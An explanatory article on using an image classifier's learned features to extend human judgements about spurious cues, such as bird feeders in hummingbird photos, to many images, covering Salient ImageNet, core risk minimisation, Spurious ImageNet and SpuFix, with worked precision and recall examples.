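# Spreading One Human Correction to Similar Images Through an Image Classifier's Learned Features

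## How a judgement about one image can reach others

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on correcting classifiers uses ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as otters, freight cars and hummingbirds, with about 1,300 training images in each. A classifier trained on these photographs makes mistakes. The straightforward fix is for people to go through the images one by one, add the missing information and train the classifier again, but this is slow and expensive with more than a million images.

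Mistakes often share a cause. A classifier that labels a photograph of an empty bird feeder "hummingbird" will probably do the same for other empty feeders, so a person who works out that the feeder caused the mistake has learned something about all of those photographs. The classifier can help find them, because it usually computes an internal number that goes up when a feeder is in the picture.

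### From pixels to class scores

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which compute in layers. The first layer works on pixel values, and each later layer works on the numbers produced by the layer before. Each of these numbers is an *activation*, the value that one unit in the network takes for a given image. Training adjusts the units until the network's answers match the labels in the training set. In the process, the units come to respond to visual patterns without anyone programming them to, typically edges and textures in the early layers and whole objects or scenes in the later ones.

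By the last layer but one, the penultimate layer, the photograph has become a list of activations. ResNet-50, a network that turns up in many of the experiments, has 2,048 of them. Call the list $a(x)$, where $x$ is the image. The rest is simple arithmetic. For each class $k$ the network holds a list of weights $u_k$, one weight per activation, and a constant $b_k$, and it computes

$$f_k(x) = u_k \cdot a(x) + b_k = \sum_j u_{kj}\,a_j(x) + b_k .$$

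The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result is the class score, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. (A further formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, without changing which class comes out on top.)

Because the score is a sum, it can be split into the contributions of individual units. For image $x$, unit $j$ adds $u_{kj}\,a_j(x)$ to the score of class $k$. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) bases its method on this split. In a made-up example, a unit with activation 4 and a "hummingbird" weight of 0.5 adds 2 points to the hummingbird score. If the runner-up class trails by 1.5 points and gets nothing from that unit, the classifier would have chosen a different class without it.

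A *learned feature* is any internal quantity of a trained network that responds to some visual pattern. It may be a single neuron, but it doesn't have to be. The common form is

$$s(x) = w \cdot a(x),$$

where $w$ is a list of weights that picks out the feature, and the activations can come from any layer. If $w$ is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, $s(x)$ is just the activation of one neuron. If many entries of $w$ differ from zero, $w$ describes a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, score medical images with exactly this formula, and for $w$ they use a concept activation vector, a direction fitted to separate images with some concept from images without it.

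Researchers began using directions because single neurons turned out to be rather poor detectors. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tried to recognise 1,189 visual concepts from the activations of AlexNet, an early image network, first with one filter at a time (a filter is roughly a neuron applied at every position in the image) and then with weighted combinations of filters. The combinations did better on average, by up to four times for some colours, and for most kinds of concept, classification accuracy levelled off only at around 50 filters. AlexNet is long out of date, but later research has moved further away from single neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the hypothesis that networks hold many more features than they have neurons, arranged as nearly perpendicular directions. A popular tool for separating these features is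 the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

In principle, any of these can help find other images. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count anything that gives each input a single number as a unit, and that number is enough to sort photographs. The choice matters more in practice, because whether the right photographs rank at the top depends on the feature chosen.

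### Core and spurious features

Once someone has found a feature that pushes the network towards a class, they have to decide whether the network should rely on it. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a visual feature *core* for a class if it is always part of the object that the class names, and *spurious* if it tends to appear alongside the object without being part of it.

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron that responds to flowers. The neuron is core for the class "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly", since a butterfly can appear without a flower. So a person who examines this neuron on butterfly photographs and calls it spurious has judged it only for that class. Applying the judgement to every image with a flower would wrongly treat the feature as spurious for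 daisies too.

Networks learn spurious features because ordinary training minimises the average error over the training set. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that nothing in this objective refers to the accompanying object or background. If a background appears with a class often enough and is easier to learn, the network will rely on it and make more errors on images without the usual pairing of class and background. Because a good average can hide very poor accuracy on one group of images, researchers divide images into groups by class and background and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

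Newer architectures also have this problem. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports spurious correlations for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and finds them without human annotation.

A spurious feature may not need correcting. People use context too, and it may be fine for a classifier to become slightly more confident about a hummingbird because a feeder is nearby. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature "harmful" only if it triggers the class on its own, when the class object is absent. Their example is a picture of a feeder with no bird that is classified as "hummingbird".

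### Five steps from an error to a correction

Stripped to essentials, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Find an error. Usually this is a photograph with a wrong answer, like the empty feeder. It can also be a right answer for a bad reason, and Singla and Feizi point out that a search guided by the model's failures will tend to miss those.
2. Find the feature implicated in the error. In the penultimate layer one can multiply each activation by its weight for the predicted class and look at the largest products.
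3. Retrieve images that activate the feature. Compute $s(x)$ for every image in the collection, sort the images by it, and keep those above some cut-off. These are the *retrieved set*.
4. Obtain a human judgement. A person looks at a few of the retrieved images, works out what pattern they share, and decides whether it belongs to the object.
5. Apply the judgement to the retrieved set, including the images that nobody has looked at.

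Actual methods vary this order. Some collect the judgement before retrieving more than a few images, and others inspect the most influential features of every class instead of looking for an error. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) starts from a person's specification for a whole class and uses a large vision-language model to turn it into corrections for individual images. Retrieval can also use overall resemblance instead of a single feature. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) passes a user's correction on to visually similar images, though its task is to label regions of an image rather than the whole image.

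The second step is easy to get wrong outside the penultimate layer. A direction in some middle layer may separate feeder photographs from all others perfectly even though the hummingbird score doesn't depend on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss this problem at length for language models, and complain that researchers often present a correlation between an internal quantity and a behaviour as if one caused the other. To show that a direction in an image classifier influences the class score, one likewise has to alter the activations along it and check that the score changes.

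The human judgement can also be wrong, because people normally see only the images that activate a feature most. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active for the dogs and the cat, so the right name for it is "pet". Someone who sees only those three pictures could just as well name it "animal", which covers all six. If the judgement is then applied to everything under that name, it will be applied to bears. Looking at weakly activating images too would expose the mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring such names. Only five passed two basic sanity checks, and scoring the strongly activating images alone was among those that failed.

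### What to do with the judgement

One use of the judgement is to annotate data. Each image in the retrieved set gets a note, such as "contains a feeder", and the classifier is left unchanged. Pahde and colleagues use the ranking to decide which images annotators should inspect, correct the notes, and then refit the direction on the corrected notes to improve the next ranking. The feature only has to track the pattern to be useful for search, whether or not the classifier relies on it. A wrong note does no harm until somebody trains or tests on it.

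A second option is to change the model, for instance by subtracting the feature's contribution from the class score or by refitting the last layer on images where the feature is weak. Unlike the first option, this works only if the feature causes the error as well as accompanying it. Mistakes are also harder to spot, because the change affects every future image in which the feature is active, and nobody has a list of those images to check.

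Another option is to store the correction without changing the training data or the model. A program then compares each new image's activations with those of the corrected image and applies the correction if the two are close enough. This makes a bad correction easy to delete, which is an advantage over retraining. But someone has to choose the distance threshold, and one that suits one part of the collection may be far too loose for another.

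### Counting hits and misses

All three uses need a decision about *reach*, that is, how far from the judged images the correction applies. It may take the form of a rank cut-off (the top 65 images), a threshold (every image with $s(x)$ above some value) or a distance. To compare choices one needs to count four kinds of image. True positives (TP) receive the correction and should. False positives (FP) receive it although the human judgement doesn't hold for them, which is over-generalisation. False negatives (FN) should receive it and don't, and true negatives (TN) are rightly left alone. The usual measures, for which Google gives the standard definitions in its developer documentation, then become:

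- precision, TP / (TP + FP): the share of corrected images that deserved the correction;
- recall, TP / (TP + FN): the share of deserving images that got it;
- false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN): the share of undeserving images that got it anyway;
- false negative rate, FN / (TP + FN): the share of deserving images that missed out, or one minus recall.

(Readers who go on to Oikarinen and colleagues should know that they use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they ask how well a name predicts a neuron and not how well a neuron finds a pattern.)

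Suppose a class holds 1,300 photographs of one dog breed, and 150 of them show water. A person has judged that the water is not part of the dog and wants to mark every photograph to which that judgement applies. The network has a feature that responds to water, and the images are sorted by how strongly that feature responds to them.

| Invented example | Top 65 images | Top 260 images |
|---|---|---|
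| With water (true positives) | 62 | 140 |
| Without water (false positives) | 3 | 120 |
| Water images missed (false negatives) | 88 | 10 |
| Precision | 95% | 54% |
| Recall | 41% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 59% | 7% |

The two columns use the same feature, ranking and human judgement, and differ only in the cut-off. With one cut-off the correction is nearly always right but misses most of the images it should reach, while with the other it reaches nearly all of them but is wrong almost half the time.

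The 54% is close to the best possible result, because the class has only 150 water images and even a perfect ranking could get no more than 150 out of 260, or 58%. Likewise, no ranking could get a recall above 43% from 65 images. The invented feature comes close to both limits. Stanford's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a textbook chapter on search engines, warns about precision at a fixed rank because it depends heavily on how many relevant items exist.

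Which column is better depends on the use. If annotators will check every retrieved image, the longer list saves them work, because they inspect 260 photographs instead of 1,300, find 140 of the 150 with water, and discard the rest. If the marks go into the data unchecked, the longer list falsely marks 120 dry photographs, and the top 65 looks much safer. But someone who removes those 65 images and retrains on the supposedly dry remainder will still be training on 88 photographs with water in them.

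In practice, nobody would know that 150 images contain water. People can easily estimate precision by looking at the retrieved images, but recall also depends on the images below the cut-off, so they can inspect a random sample of those too. In the example, 1,235 images fall below rank 65 and about 7% of them contain water, so a sample of 100 would probably include several and show that the correction has not reached every image it should.

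A fixed threshold can also become less precise when the collection changes. Suppose the activation at rank 65 is used as the threshold for 100,000 new photographs, only 100 of which show water, and the error rates stay the same. The threshold would select about 41 of the water photographs and about 260 of the other 99,900, or roughly 0.3%. Precision would drop from 95% to about 14% because water is rarer, even though the feature and threshold are the same.

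## Labelling a neuron from five images: Salient ImageNet

In the water example, we assumed that somebody had already found the right feature. ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate units and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which makes about two million class-feature pairs, far too many for people to look at. Any method that relies on human judgement therefore needs a way to choose which features people will see.

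### Starting from the mistakes

One natural choice is the features that go with mistakes. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, built a tool on this idea and named it Barlow, after the psychologist Horace Barlow. It takes the images of one class, marks each as right or wrong, and looks for the activations that reveal most about the mark. The measure is mutual information,

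$$I(E; a_j) = H(E) - H(E \mid a_j),$$

where $E$ is 1 if the classifier gets the image wrong and 0 if it gets it right, $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is how much less uncertain one is about an error after seeing the activation. Barlow keeps the 20 units with the highest values and fits a small decision tree to them, with at most three yes-or-no questions on any path.

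A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the purses in ImageNet's training set. One of the units Barlow picked out seemed to respond to buckles. Among purse images where its activation was below 0.364, the error rate rose to 41.8%, and these images accounted for 64% of all errors on purses. Barlow can also start from the images that the classifier assigns to a class. Of the images classified as "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, 20.9% were something else, and the share rose to 31.8% where a unit for dog collars was only weakly active.

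These rules only describe correlations, and a person still has to interpret them. A collar isn't part of a dog, so it is a spurious feature. A buckle is part of a purse, but the classifier gives it too much weight.

Singla and Feizi dropped Barlow's criterion because it misses the cases mentioned earlier in which the classifier is right for a bad reason. If the classifier gets every image of a class right, there is no uncertainty about $E$, so $H(E)$ is zero and every unit has zero mutual information with $E$, even a background unit that produced all the right answers.

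Their replacement ignores errors altogether. For class $k$ and unit $j$, the importance score is

$$IV_{k,j} = u_{kj}\,\bar a_j(k),$$

where $\bar a_j(k)$ is the mean activation of the unit over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $u_{kj}$ is the class weight. This is the contribution to the class score from the previous section, averaged over many images. Singla and Feizi kept the five units with the highest scores for each class.

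One drawback of this change is that the buckle would now count as core, because the scheme has no label for a part of the object that the classifier gives too much weight. A high score also doesn't prove that a unit determines the prediction. If a water unit adds three points to "drake" and three points to every other water bird, it doesn't help the classifier tell them apart.

### A network whose neurons people can read

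Both teams took their units from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In adversarial training, an algorithm looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. Researchers call a network trained this way robust.

Singla and Feizi use a robust network because people can make sense of its units. When a program adjusts a photograph's pixels to increase the activation of one unit in an ordinary network, the changes are usually impossible to see or interpret. In a robust network, they tend to bring out something recognisable, such as the limbs and tail of a monkey. Singla and Feizi use these amplified images to show people what a unit responds to.

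They also use heatmaps. Before ResNet-50 reduces a unit to a single activation, the unit has a separate value for each cell of a coarse grid laid over the image. Rescaling these values to between 0 and 1 and stretching the grid to the size of the photograph gives a *neural activation map*, a soft mask that is close to 1 where the unit responds most. A heatmap is this map laid over the photograph in colour. In one example, the photographs all contain sky, water and ground, and the heatmaps highlight the ground. In another, the heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires around it, and only the amplified image shows that the unit responds to wires.

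This doesn't always work. When 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft tried Barlow, each on two groups of images, four could not describe the feature behind one of the groups. Some of these features combined two or more things, such as sky and wires, a problem covered in a later section.

The robust network serves only as a detector. Most classifiers that people want to check are ordinary ones, whose units may respond to other patterns. A label on a robust unit therefore describes something in the photographs, and showing that another classifier uses it requires a separate test.

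### What the workers judged

Singla and Feizi recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each task covered one unit and one class. The worker saw five images, each with a heatmap and an amplified version. These were the images that activated the unit most among those the robust network assigned to the class. The worker also saw the name and definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three sample photographs.

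The worker then said whether the highlighted pattern was part of the main object, part of a separate object, or background. Five workers did each task. A feature counted as core for the class if most workers chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose either of the other answers.

Workers' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In early trials, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then called limbs spurious for "dog", since people can recognise a dog without seeing its legs. The final version instead asked whether the feature was part of the object. A "spurious" label therefore means that the feature isn't part of the object, but doesn't settle whether a classifier may use it.

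The study covered 232 classes, chosen because two networks did especially well or especially badly on them. Each class had five features, for a total of 1,160 class-feature pairs. Workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious and 1,000 core. 93 classes had at least one spurious feature, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five were spurious.

The real number is probably higher, because spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than further up the ranking, and the study didn't look past the fifth. Singla and Feizi also warn that their approach may miss cues with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. A heatmap can't isolate a cue that is spread over a whole person the way it can isolate a collar.

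### From five images to 65

To spread each label, Singla and Feizi ranked the class's training images by how strongly they activated the neuron and kept the top 65, about 5% of the class. All 65 received the label, and each image's neural activation map showed where the core or spurious pattern was.

The five images used to label the neuron were selected slightly differently from the 65 that received its label. The robust network had predicted that the five belonged to the class, whereas the 65 had that class label in ImageNet. So a picture of a feeder that ImageNet labels as another class could help decide what a neuron means for "hummingbird" without being retrieved itself.

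Salient ImageNet has 52,521 images. The 1,160 pairs produce 75,400 masks, more than the number of images, because many images rank in the top 65 for more than one feature. Workers were paid ten cents for each of the 5,800 answers used to label the pairs, or about $580 in total, far less than marking the same regions by hand would have cost.

Singla and Feizi ran a second crowd study to test whether a label that fits the top five images still fits at rank 65. Workers saw the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked images from each set of 65, with heatmaps, and said whether both groups focused on the same visual attribute. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most of the five workers said yes, which is the basis for the paper's claim that its labels generalise with 95% accuracy.

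The 95% is a share of features, not of correctly marked images. Workers saw only 10 of the 65 images in each set and gave a single answer about those 10. A feature could pass even if one of the five lowest-ranked heatmaps highlighted the wrong thing. A feature that failed might be right for the first 50 images and go wrong only near the end.

The bottom of the ranking was the right place to check, because errors are most likely there. A pattern still present at ranks 61 to 65 is probably present at rank 30 too. Precision per image is likely to be high for the features that passed, though the study reports no figure for it.

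This round of validation did not measure recall, because nobody checked the images ranked 66th or lower, many of which could show the same pattern. It also left out the 1,000 core features.

Singla and Feizi suggest trying cut-offs other than 65 for a feature, looking at the top and bottom five images each time, until both groups show the desired attribute. Each feature would then have its own cut-off, but a person would have to look at a few more images.

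### From 65 images to 260

A year later, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi used the same procedure to label five features for each of the other 768 classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022). This brought the total to 5,000 class-feature pairs, 4,370 core and 630 spurious, with at least one spurious feature in 357 classes. They also checked the labels on a much larger set of images, 260 per feature, which is a fifth of each class.

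| | 2021 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Images per feature | 65 | 260 |
| Images shown to workers | 5 highest, 5 lowest | 5 lowest, 10 at random from the rest |
| Questions | Same attribute in both groups? | Which heatmaps look out of place? Same attribute in all three groups? |
| Features tested | 160 spurious | 4,370 core, 630 spurious |
| Core features that passed | not tested | 96.48% |
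| Spurious features that passed | 95% | 86.83% |

The fall from 95% to 86.83% for spurious features suggests that labels are less reliable when spread to more images, but it doesn't measure how much less, because the tests differed. The new test included images from the middle of the ranking and asked workers about individual heatmaps, so they had more chances to spot a problem. The pass mark may also have been stricter, since the paper's main text gives it as a majority of the five workers, while an appendix gives it as at least four. About three quarters of the spurious features also came from classes that were not in the first study. A clean comparison would run one test on the same features at both cut-offs.

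The gap between core and spurious features is easier to interpret because both went through the same test. About 3.5% of the core features failed, compared with about 13% of the spurious ones. Spurious features probably failed more often because nearly every photograph of a class shows the object, while only some show the accompanying feeder or water. As in the water example, fewer than 260 images may show the pattern, so the top 260 would include images without it. The same cut-off can therefore be lower than necessary for a dog's face but far too high for the water behind it.

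Singla and colleagues also report a combined pass rate of 95.26%, close to the 95% from the first study. Core features make up 87% of the pairs, so they largely determine the combined rate. For anyone who wants to use the spurious labels, the relevant pass rate is 86.83%.

### One neuron, several labels

Because of cases like the flower neuron, Salient ImageNet assigns each label to a pair of a class and a feature. One unit, which seems to respond to mountains, is spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for "mountains", "valley" and "volcano". If "spurious" were stored for the unit alone, the label would be wrong for the last three classes, and no cut-off within a class could correct that.

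Even within one class, a spurious feature can help or hurt the network's predictions. Singla and colleagues describe a photograph in which most of a matchstick lies outside the frame. The flame, which workers had judged spurious, helps the robust network classify the image correctly. In another photograph, what looks like a cloudy sky leads the same network to misclassify a fireboat as an airship.

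To see which happens more often, Salient ImageNet compared the images that the robust network wrongly assigned to each class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrong images had higher spurious activations and lower core activations, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 classes it was the other way round. In most of the 324 classes compared, both kinds of activation moved in the same direction, so the analysis doesn't show which kind of feature caused the errors. It does suggest that removing every feature labelled spurious would sometimes remove useful evidence, such as the flame.

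### Testing classifiers with the masks

The masks make it possible to check whether an ordinary classifier uses what the robust network detected. Singla and Feizi add random noise to the marked region,

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m),$$

where $m$ is the mask, $z$ is random noise, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. At their usual $\sigma = 0.25$, people can still see what is in the picture. If the classifier's accuracy drops, the region mattered to its answers.

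The most striking case in Salient ImageNet is "drake", the male duck. In 2021, a standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the 65 selected drake images correctly. Adding noise to any region marked spurious, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points (27 images), while adding it to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points (three images).

The same test shows that the label is a poor guide to how much a classifier depends on a feature. Workers judged one unit spurious for "black swan", "red-breasted merganser" and "hippopotamus", all animals that live in or near water. Adding noise to the region that unit marks lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.6 points on the swans, 3.1 on the mergansers and 27.7 on the hippopotamuses.

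In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, Singla and Feizi found that noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This comparison is fairly lenient because it can compare the spurious feature where noise does the most damage with the core feature where it does the least.

A background mask may cover more of the picture and so let in more noise, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they repeated the test with similar total amounts of noise. The 2022 work revealed a more serious problem. Some masks that focus on the background also cover much of the object, so noise in a "spurious" region can obscure the animal too. This may explain part of the drake result.

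Singla and colleagues therefore stopped using the spurious masks for testing. They combined the core masks of each image, enlarged them to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside as non-core. A classifier's *core accuracy* is then its accuracy with noise outside the object, and its *spurious accuracy* is its accuracy with noise on the object. A classifier that relies on the object should have a high core accuracy and a low spurious accuracy. Because some classifiers tolerate noise better than others wherever it falls, Singla and colleagues divide the gap by the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy:

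$$\text{RCS} = \frac{acc_C - acc_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{acc_C + acc_S}{2}.$$

They call this relative core sensitivity (RCS). A classifier with a core accuracy of 52% and a spurious accuracy of 12% has a gap of 40 points. The two accuracies average 32%, and the largest possible gap for that average is 64 points, so its RCS is 40/64, or about 0.62.

Among 42 classifiers available in 2022, convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 averaged 0.41 and transformers averaged 0.23, so by this measure transformers relied more on what surrounds the object. That result needs some caution, because DeiT-B, one of the transformers, lost only about one point with noise outside the object and four with noise on it, so its score is based on small differences. Adversarial training, which makes a network's units more legible, lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, meaning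 they focused somewhat less on the object.

### Training on the core regions

The original Salient ImageNet was too small for training, which was one reason for extending it. With masks for all 1,000 classes, Singla and colleagues could put the judgements into the training process itself, using a method they call core risk minimisation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\, y\big).$$

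Here $c$ is the core mask, $y$ the correct class, $f_\theta$ the network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the usual penalty for a wrong answer. Noise covers everything outside the core region, and the network is trained to predict the correct class anyway. If an image has no core mask, setting $c$ to 1 everywhere removes the noise and leaves ordinary training. This method doesn't use the "spurious" labels directly, so only the workers' judgement that a feature is *core* spreads to the training images.

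The training masks also cover far more images than the crowd study checked. Workers had validated core masks on 565,950 different images, about 44% of the training and test sets combined. For training, Singla and colleagues applied the maps of all of a class's core features to every training image of that class, however weakly the units responded. They accept that this makes the masks noisier. Since rescaling stretches each map to run from 0 to 1, an image without the pattern will generally still have some region marked as core.

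In practice they trained ResNet-50 in two ways, separately and together. One adds the noise to randomly chosen batches of images. The other, saliency regularisation, adds a penalty when small changes to pixels outside the core region would change the loss. The results, averaged over four runs, were:

| Training (2022) | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
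| Ordinary | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% | 0.692 |
| Saliency regularisation | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% | 0.759 |

Both methods raised core accuracy by nearly 12 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. Spurious accuracy fell, so the network hadn't just become more tolerant of noise in general. This is good evidence that labelling neurons, which takes little effort, can change what a network relies on.

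Part of the gain may have another explanation. In training, the noise-free part of an altered picture was always the part that mattered, so the network may have learned to give more weight to any region without noise. This would raise core accuracy and lower spurious accuracy, because the clean region in the spurious accuracy test is the background. Singla and colleagues saw networks overfit to the noise, so they left it out of about half the batches. Unaltered photographs of objects in unusual places would be a better test, since they have no added noise to show which region matters.

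### Later uses of the labels

Researchers have since used the labels from 2021 and 2022 in several ways, including to rank all the images of a class by how many spurious cues they contain (described in the next section) and to benchmark programs that try to explain neurons automatically. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) generated images that strongly activate a chosen unit or class, then asked 100 people to compare the results with Salient ImageNet's heatmaps.

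In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) automate the search for a unit's name. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them is the score used to guide the next proposal. They tried this on spurious features of a robust ResNet-50 and got readable names for many of them. It worked less well on a feature for graduation attire, partly because the search began from ImageNet class names unrelated to it. Even a correct name doesn't establish whether the pattern belongs to the object, which Singla and Feizi asked their workers to judge.

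Other research starts from named concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares the last-layer neurons of a newer version of ResNet-50 with lists of valid and spurious concepts for 26 ImageNet classes. *SpurLens* (2025) has GPT-4 propose 32 possible spurious cues for each of 100 classes and measures how much each cue affects models that handle both images and text. For "great white shark", the largest performance gap was 7.3 points for boats in Qwen2-VL and 20.7 points for fish in LLaVA 1.6. Each figure is the largest of 32, so chance may have inflated it a little.

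## Labelling directions for each class and ranking its images

Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for "hummingbird", although the bird feeder is an obvious candidate. This is probably because Singla and Feizi kept the five neurons with the highest average contribution to the class score, and an average favours features that appear in every photograph. Suppose a beak adds 2 points to the score of every hummingbird photograph, while a feeder adds 3 points to 15% of them and nothing to the rest. The feeder then averages only 0.45 points, so it ranks below the beak. But of the two, only the feeder's contribution varies between photographs, so ranking neurons by variation would put the feeder first.

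Neuhaus and colleagues search for variation. They count a visible feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%.

### From contributions to components

The calculation uses the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and runs separately for each class. For class $k$ and image $x$, it starts by multiplying each activation by its class weight:

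$$\psi_k(x) = u_k \odot a(x).$$

This gives a list of what each of the 2,048 units contributes to the class score. Subtracting $\bar\psi_k$, the average of these lists over the class's training images, then shows how the image differs from a typical member of its class.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction $v_1$ along which these differences vary most. The next direction, $v_2$, is perpendicular to $v_1$ and captures the most remaining variation, and so on up to $v_{2048}$. (Mathematically, these are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the lists.) Each direction is a component, a mixture of units that belongs to one class only. Component $l$ contributes

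$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = (\mathbf{1}\cdot v_l)\,\big(v_l\cdot(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k)\big)$$

to the class score. The second bracket measures how far the image lies from the class average along the direction. In the first, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, so the bracket adds up the entries of $v_l$ and converts that distance into points. If the entries add up to zero, the component contributes nothing, however much the images vary along it.

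The full score is then

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \mathbf{1}\cdot\bar\psi_k + b_k .$$

The last two terms are the same for every image. The calculation is exact, so anyone who removes a component knows exactly how much the class's score will fall.

### What the labellers saw

Two automatic steps reduce the 2,048 components of each class to ten. The first keeps the 128 with the most variation. For each of these, a program starts from a plain grey picture and adjusts the pixels to increase that component's contribution. The second step keeps the ten components whose generated pictures the network most confidently assigns to the class. If one of these pictures shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification. Singla and Feizi's amplified images were weaker evidence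 that a pattern is enough by itself, because they started from photographs that already contained the pattern.

For each component, the labeller, a machine-learning researcher, saw the generated picture, the five training images to which the component contributed most, and heatmaps of where the component responded. Each picture came with its class probability. A component counted as spurious only if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training images contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the class object.

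Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person reviewed these and removed the ones they disagreed with, which left 322 components in 233 classes. This check could only catch components wrongly marked as spurious, because nobody reviewed the components the researcher had not marked.

The total is lower than the 630 spurious features in Salient ImageNet, mostly because the conditions are stricter. To compare the methods more directly, Neuhaus and colleagues calculated components for the same network that Singla and Feizi had used, then compared each class's top five components with its top five neurons. The neurons overlapped much more than the components. For "badger", three of the five neurons had exactly the same top five images. For "groom", four neurons responded to almost the same pictures,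 yet crowd workers had voted three of them spurious and one core. The components for "groom" separated brides, ceilings with lights, and trees. PCA also produced some duplicates, such as two components for "lumbermill" that both showed tree trunks, but these were less common.

### Pictures of the cue without the object

A labelled component can also rank photographs from outside ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues applied their components to OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, to look for real pictures that contain the spurious cue but not the object.

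In a first, strict search, they took the top 625 images that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept an image only if three ordinary classifiers also assigned it to the class and the object was absent. This left 77 images for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", where the cue is graffiti. Many of the hummingbird images showed red flowers, partly because OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders. The name "feeder" was therefore too narrow for what the component detects, but the judgement that it isn't part of the bird also held for the flowers.

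For their test set, *Spurious ImageNet*, they relaxed the rule so that only two of the four classifiers had to predict the class. Two people then sorted the top-ranked images by whether they showed the class object, the cue without the object, or neither. An image entered the test set only if both people judged that it showed the cue without the object. The test set has 75 images for each of 100 components, with each component from a different class.

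The test compares these 7,500 images with ordinary test photographs of the same classes, using the area under the curve (AUC) for each class. For hummingbirds, for example, the AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random photograph of a hummingbird than to a random photograph of a feeder without one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that can't tell the two apart scores 0.5. Among classifiers available by 2023, the robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630 and ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, averaged 0.803. A vision transformer, ViT-B, averaged 0.850, and a version first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with many more classes, averaged 0.917. The larger collection has separate classes for some of the cues, such as feeders and flags, which probably helps.

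A model with a high AUC can still make many mistakes, because AUC compares probabilities regardless of which class has the highest one. A ConvNeXt-L trained on the larger set had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but still gave the label "quill" to more than 70% of the pictures that showed handwriting but no quill.

The filtering makes the contents of the images reliable, but every image had already fooled at least two of four particular classifiers, so the test can't measure how often feeders fool classifiers in general. It may also be harder for those four and similar classifiers. ConvNeXt-B, one of the four, scored 0.802, while a less accurate ResNet-50 scored 0.851.

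### SpuFix

The labelled components also provide a correction that needs no retraining. Neuhaus and colleagues call it SpuFix:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\},$$

where $S_k$ is the set of components judged spurious for class $k$. If a picture of a bee on a feeder scores 14 for "hummingbird" and 12 for "bee", and the feeder component accounts for 3 of the 14 points, SpuFix lowers the hummingbird score to 11 and "bee" wins.

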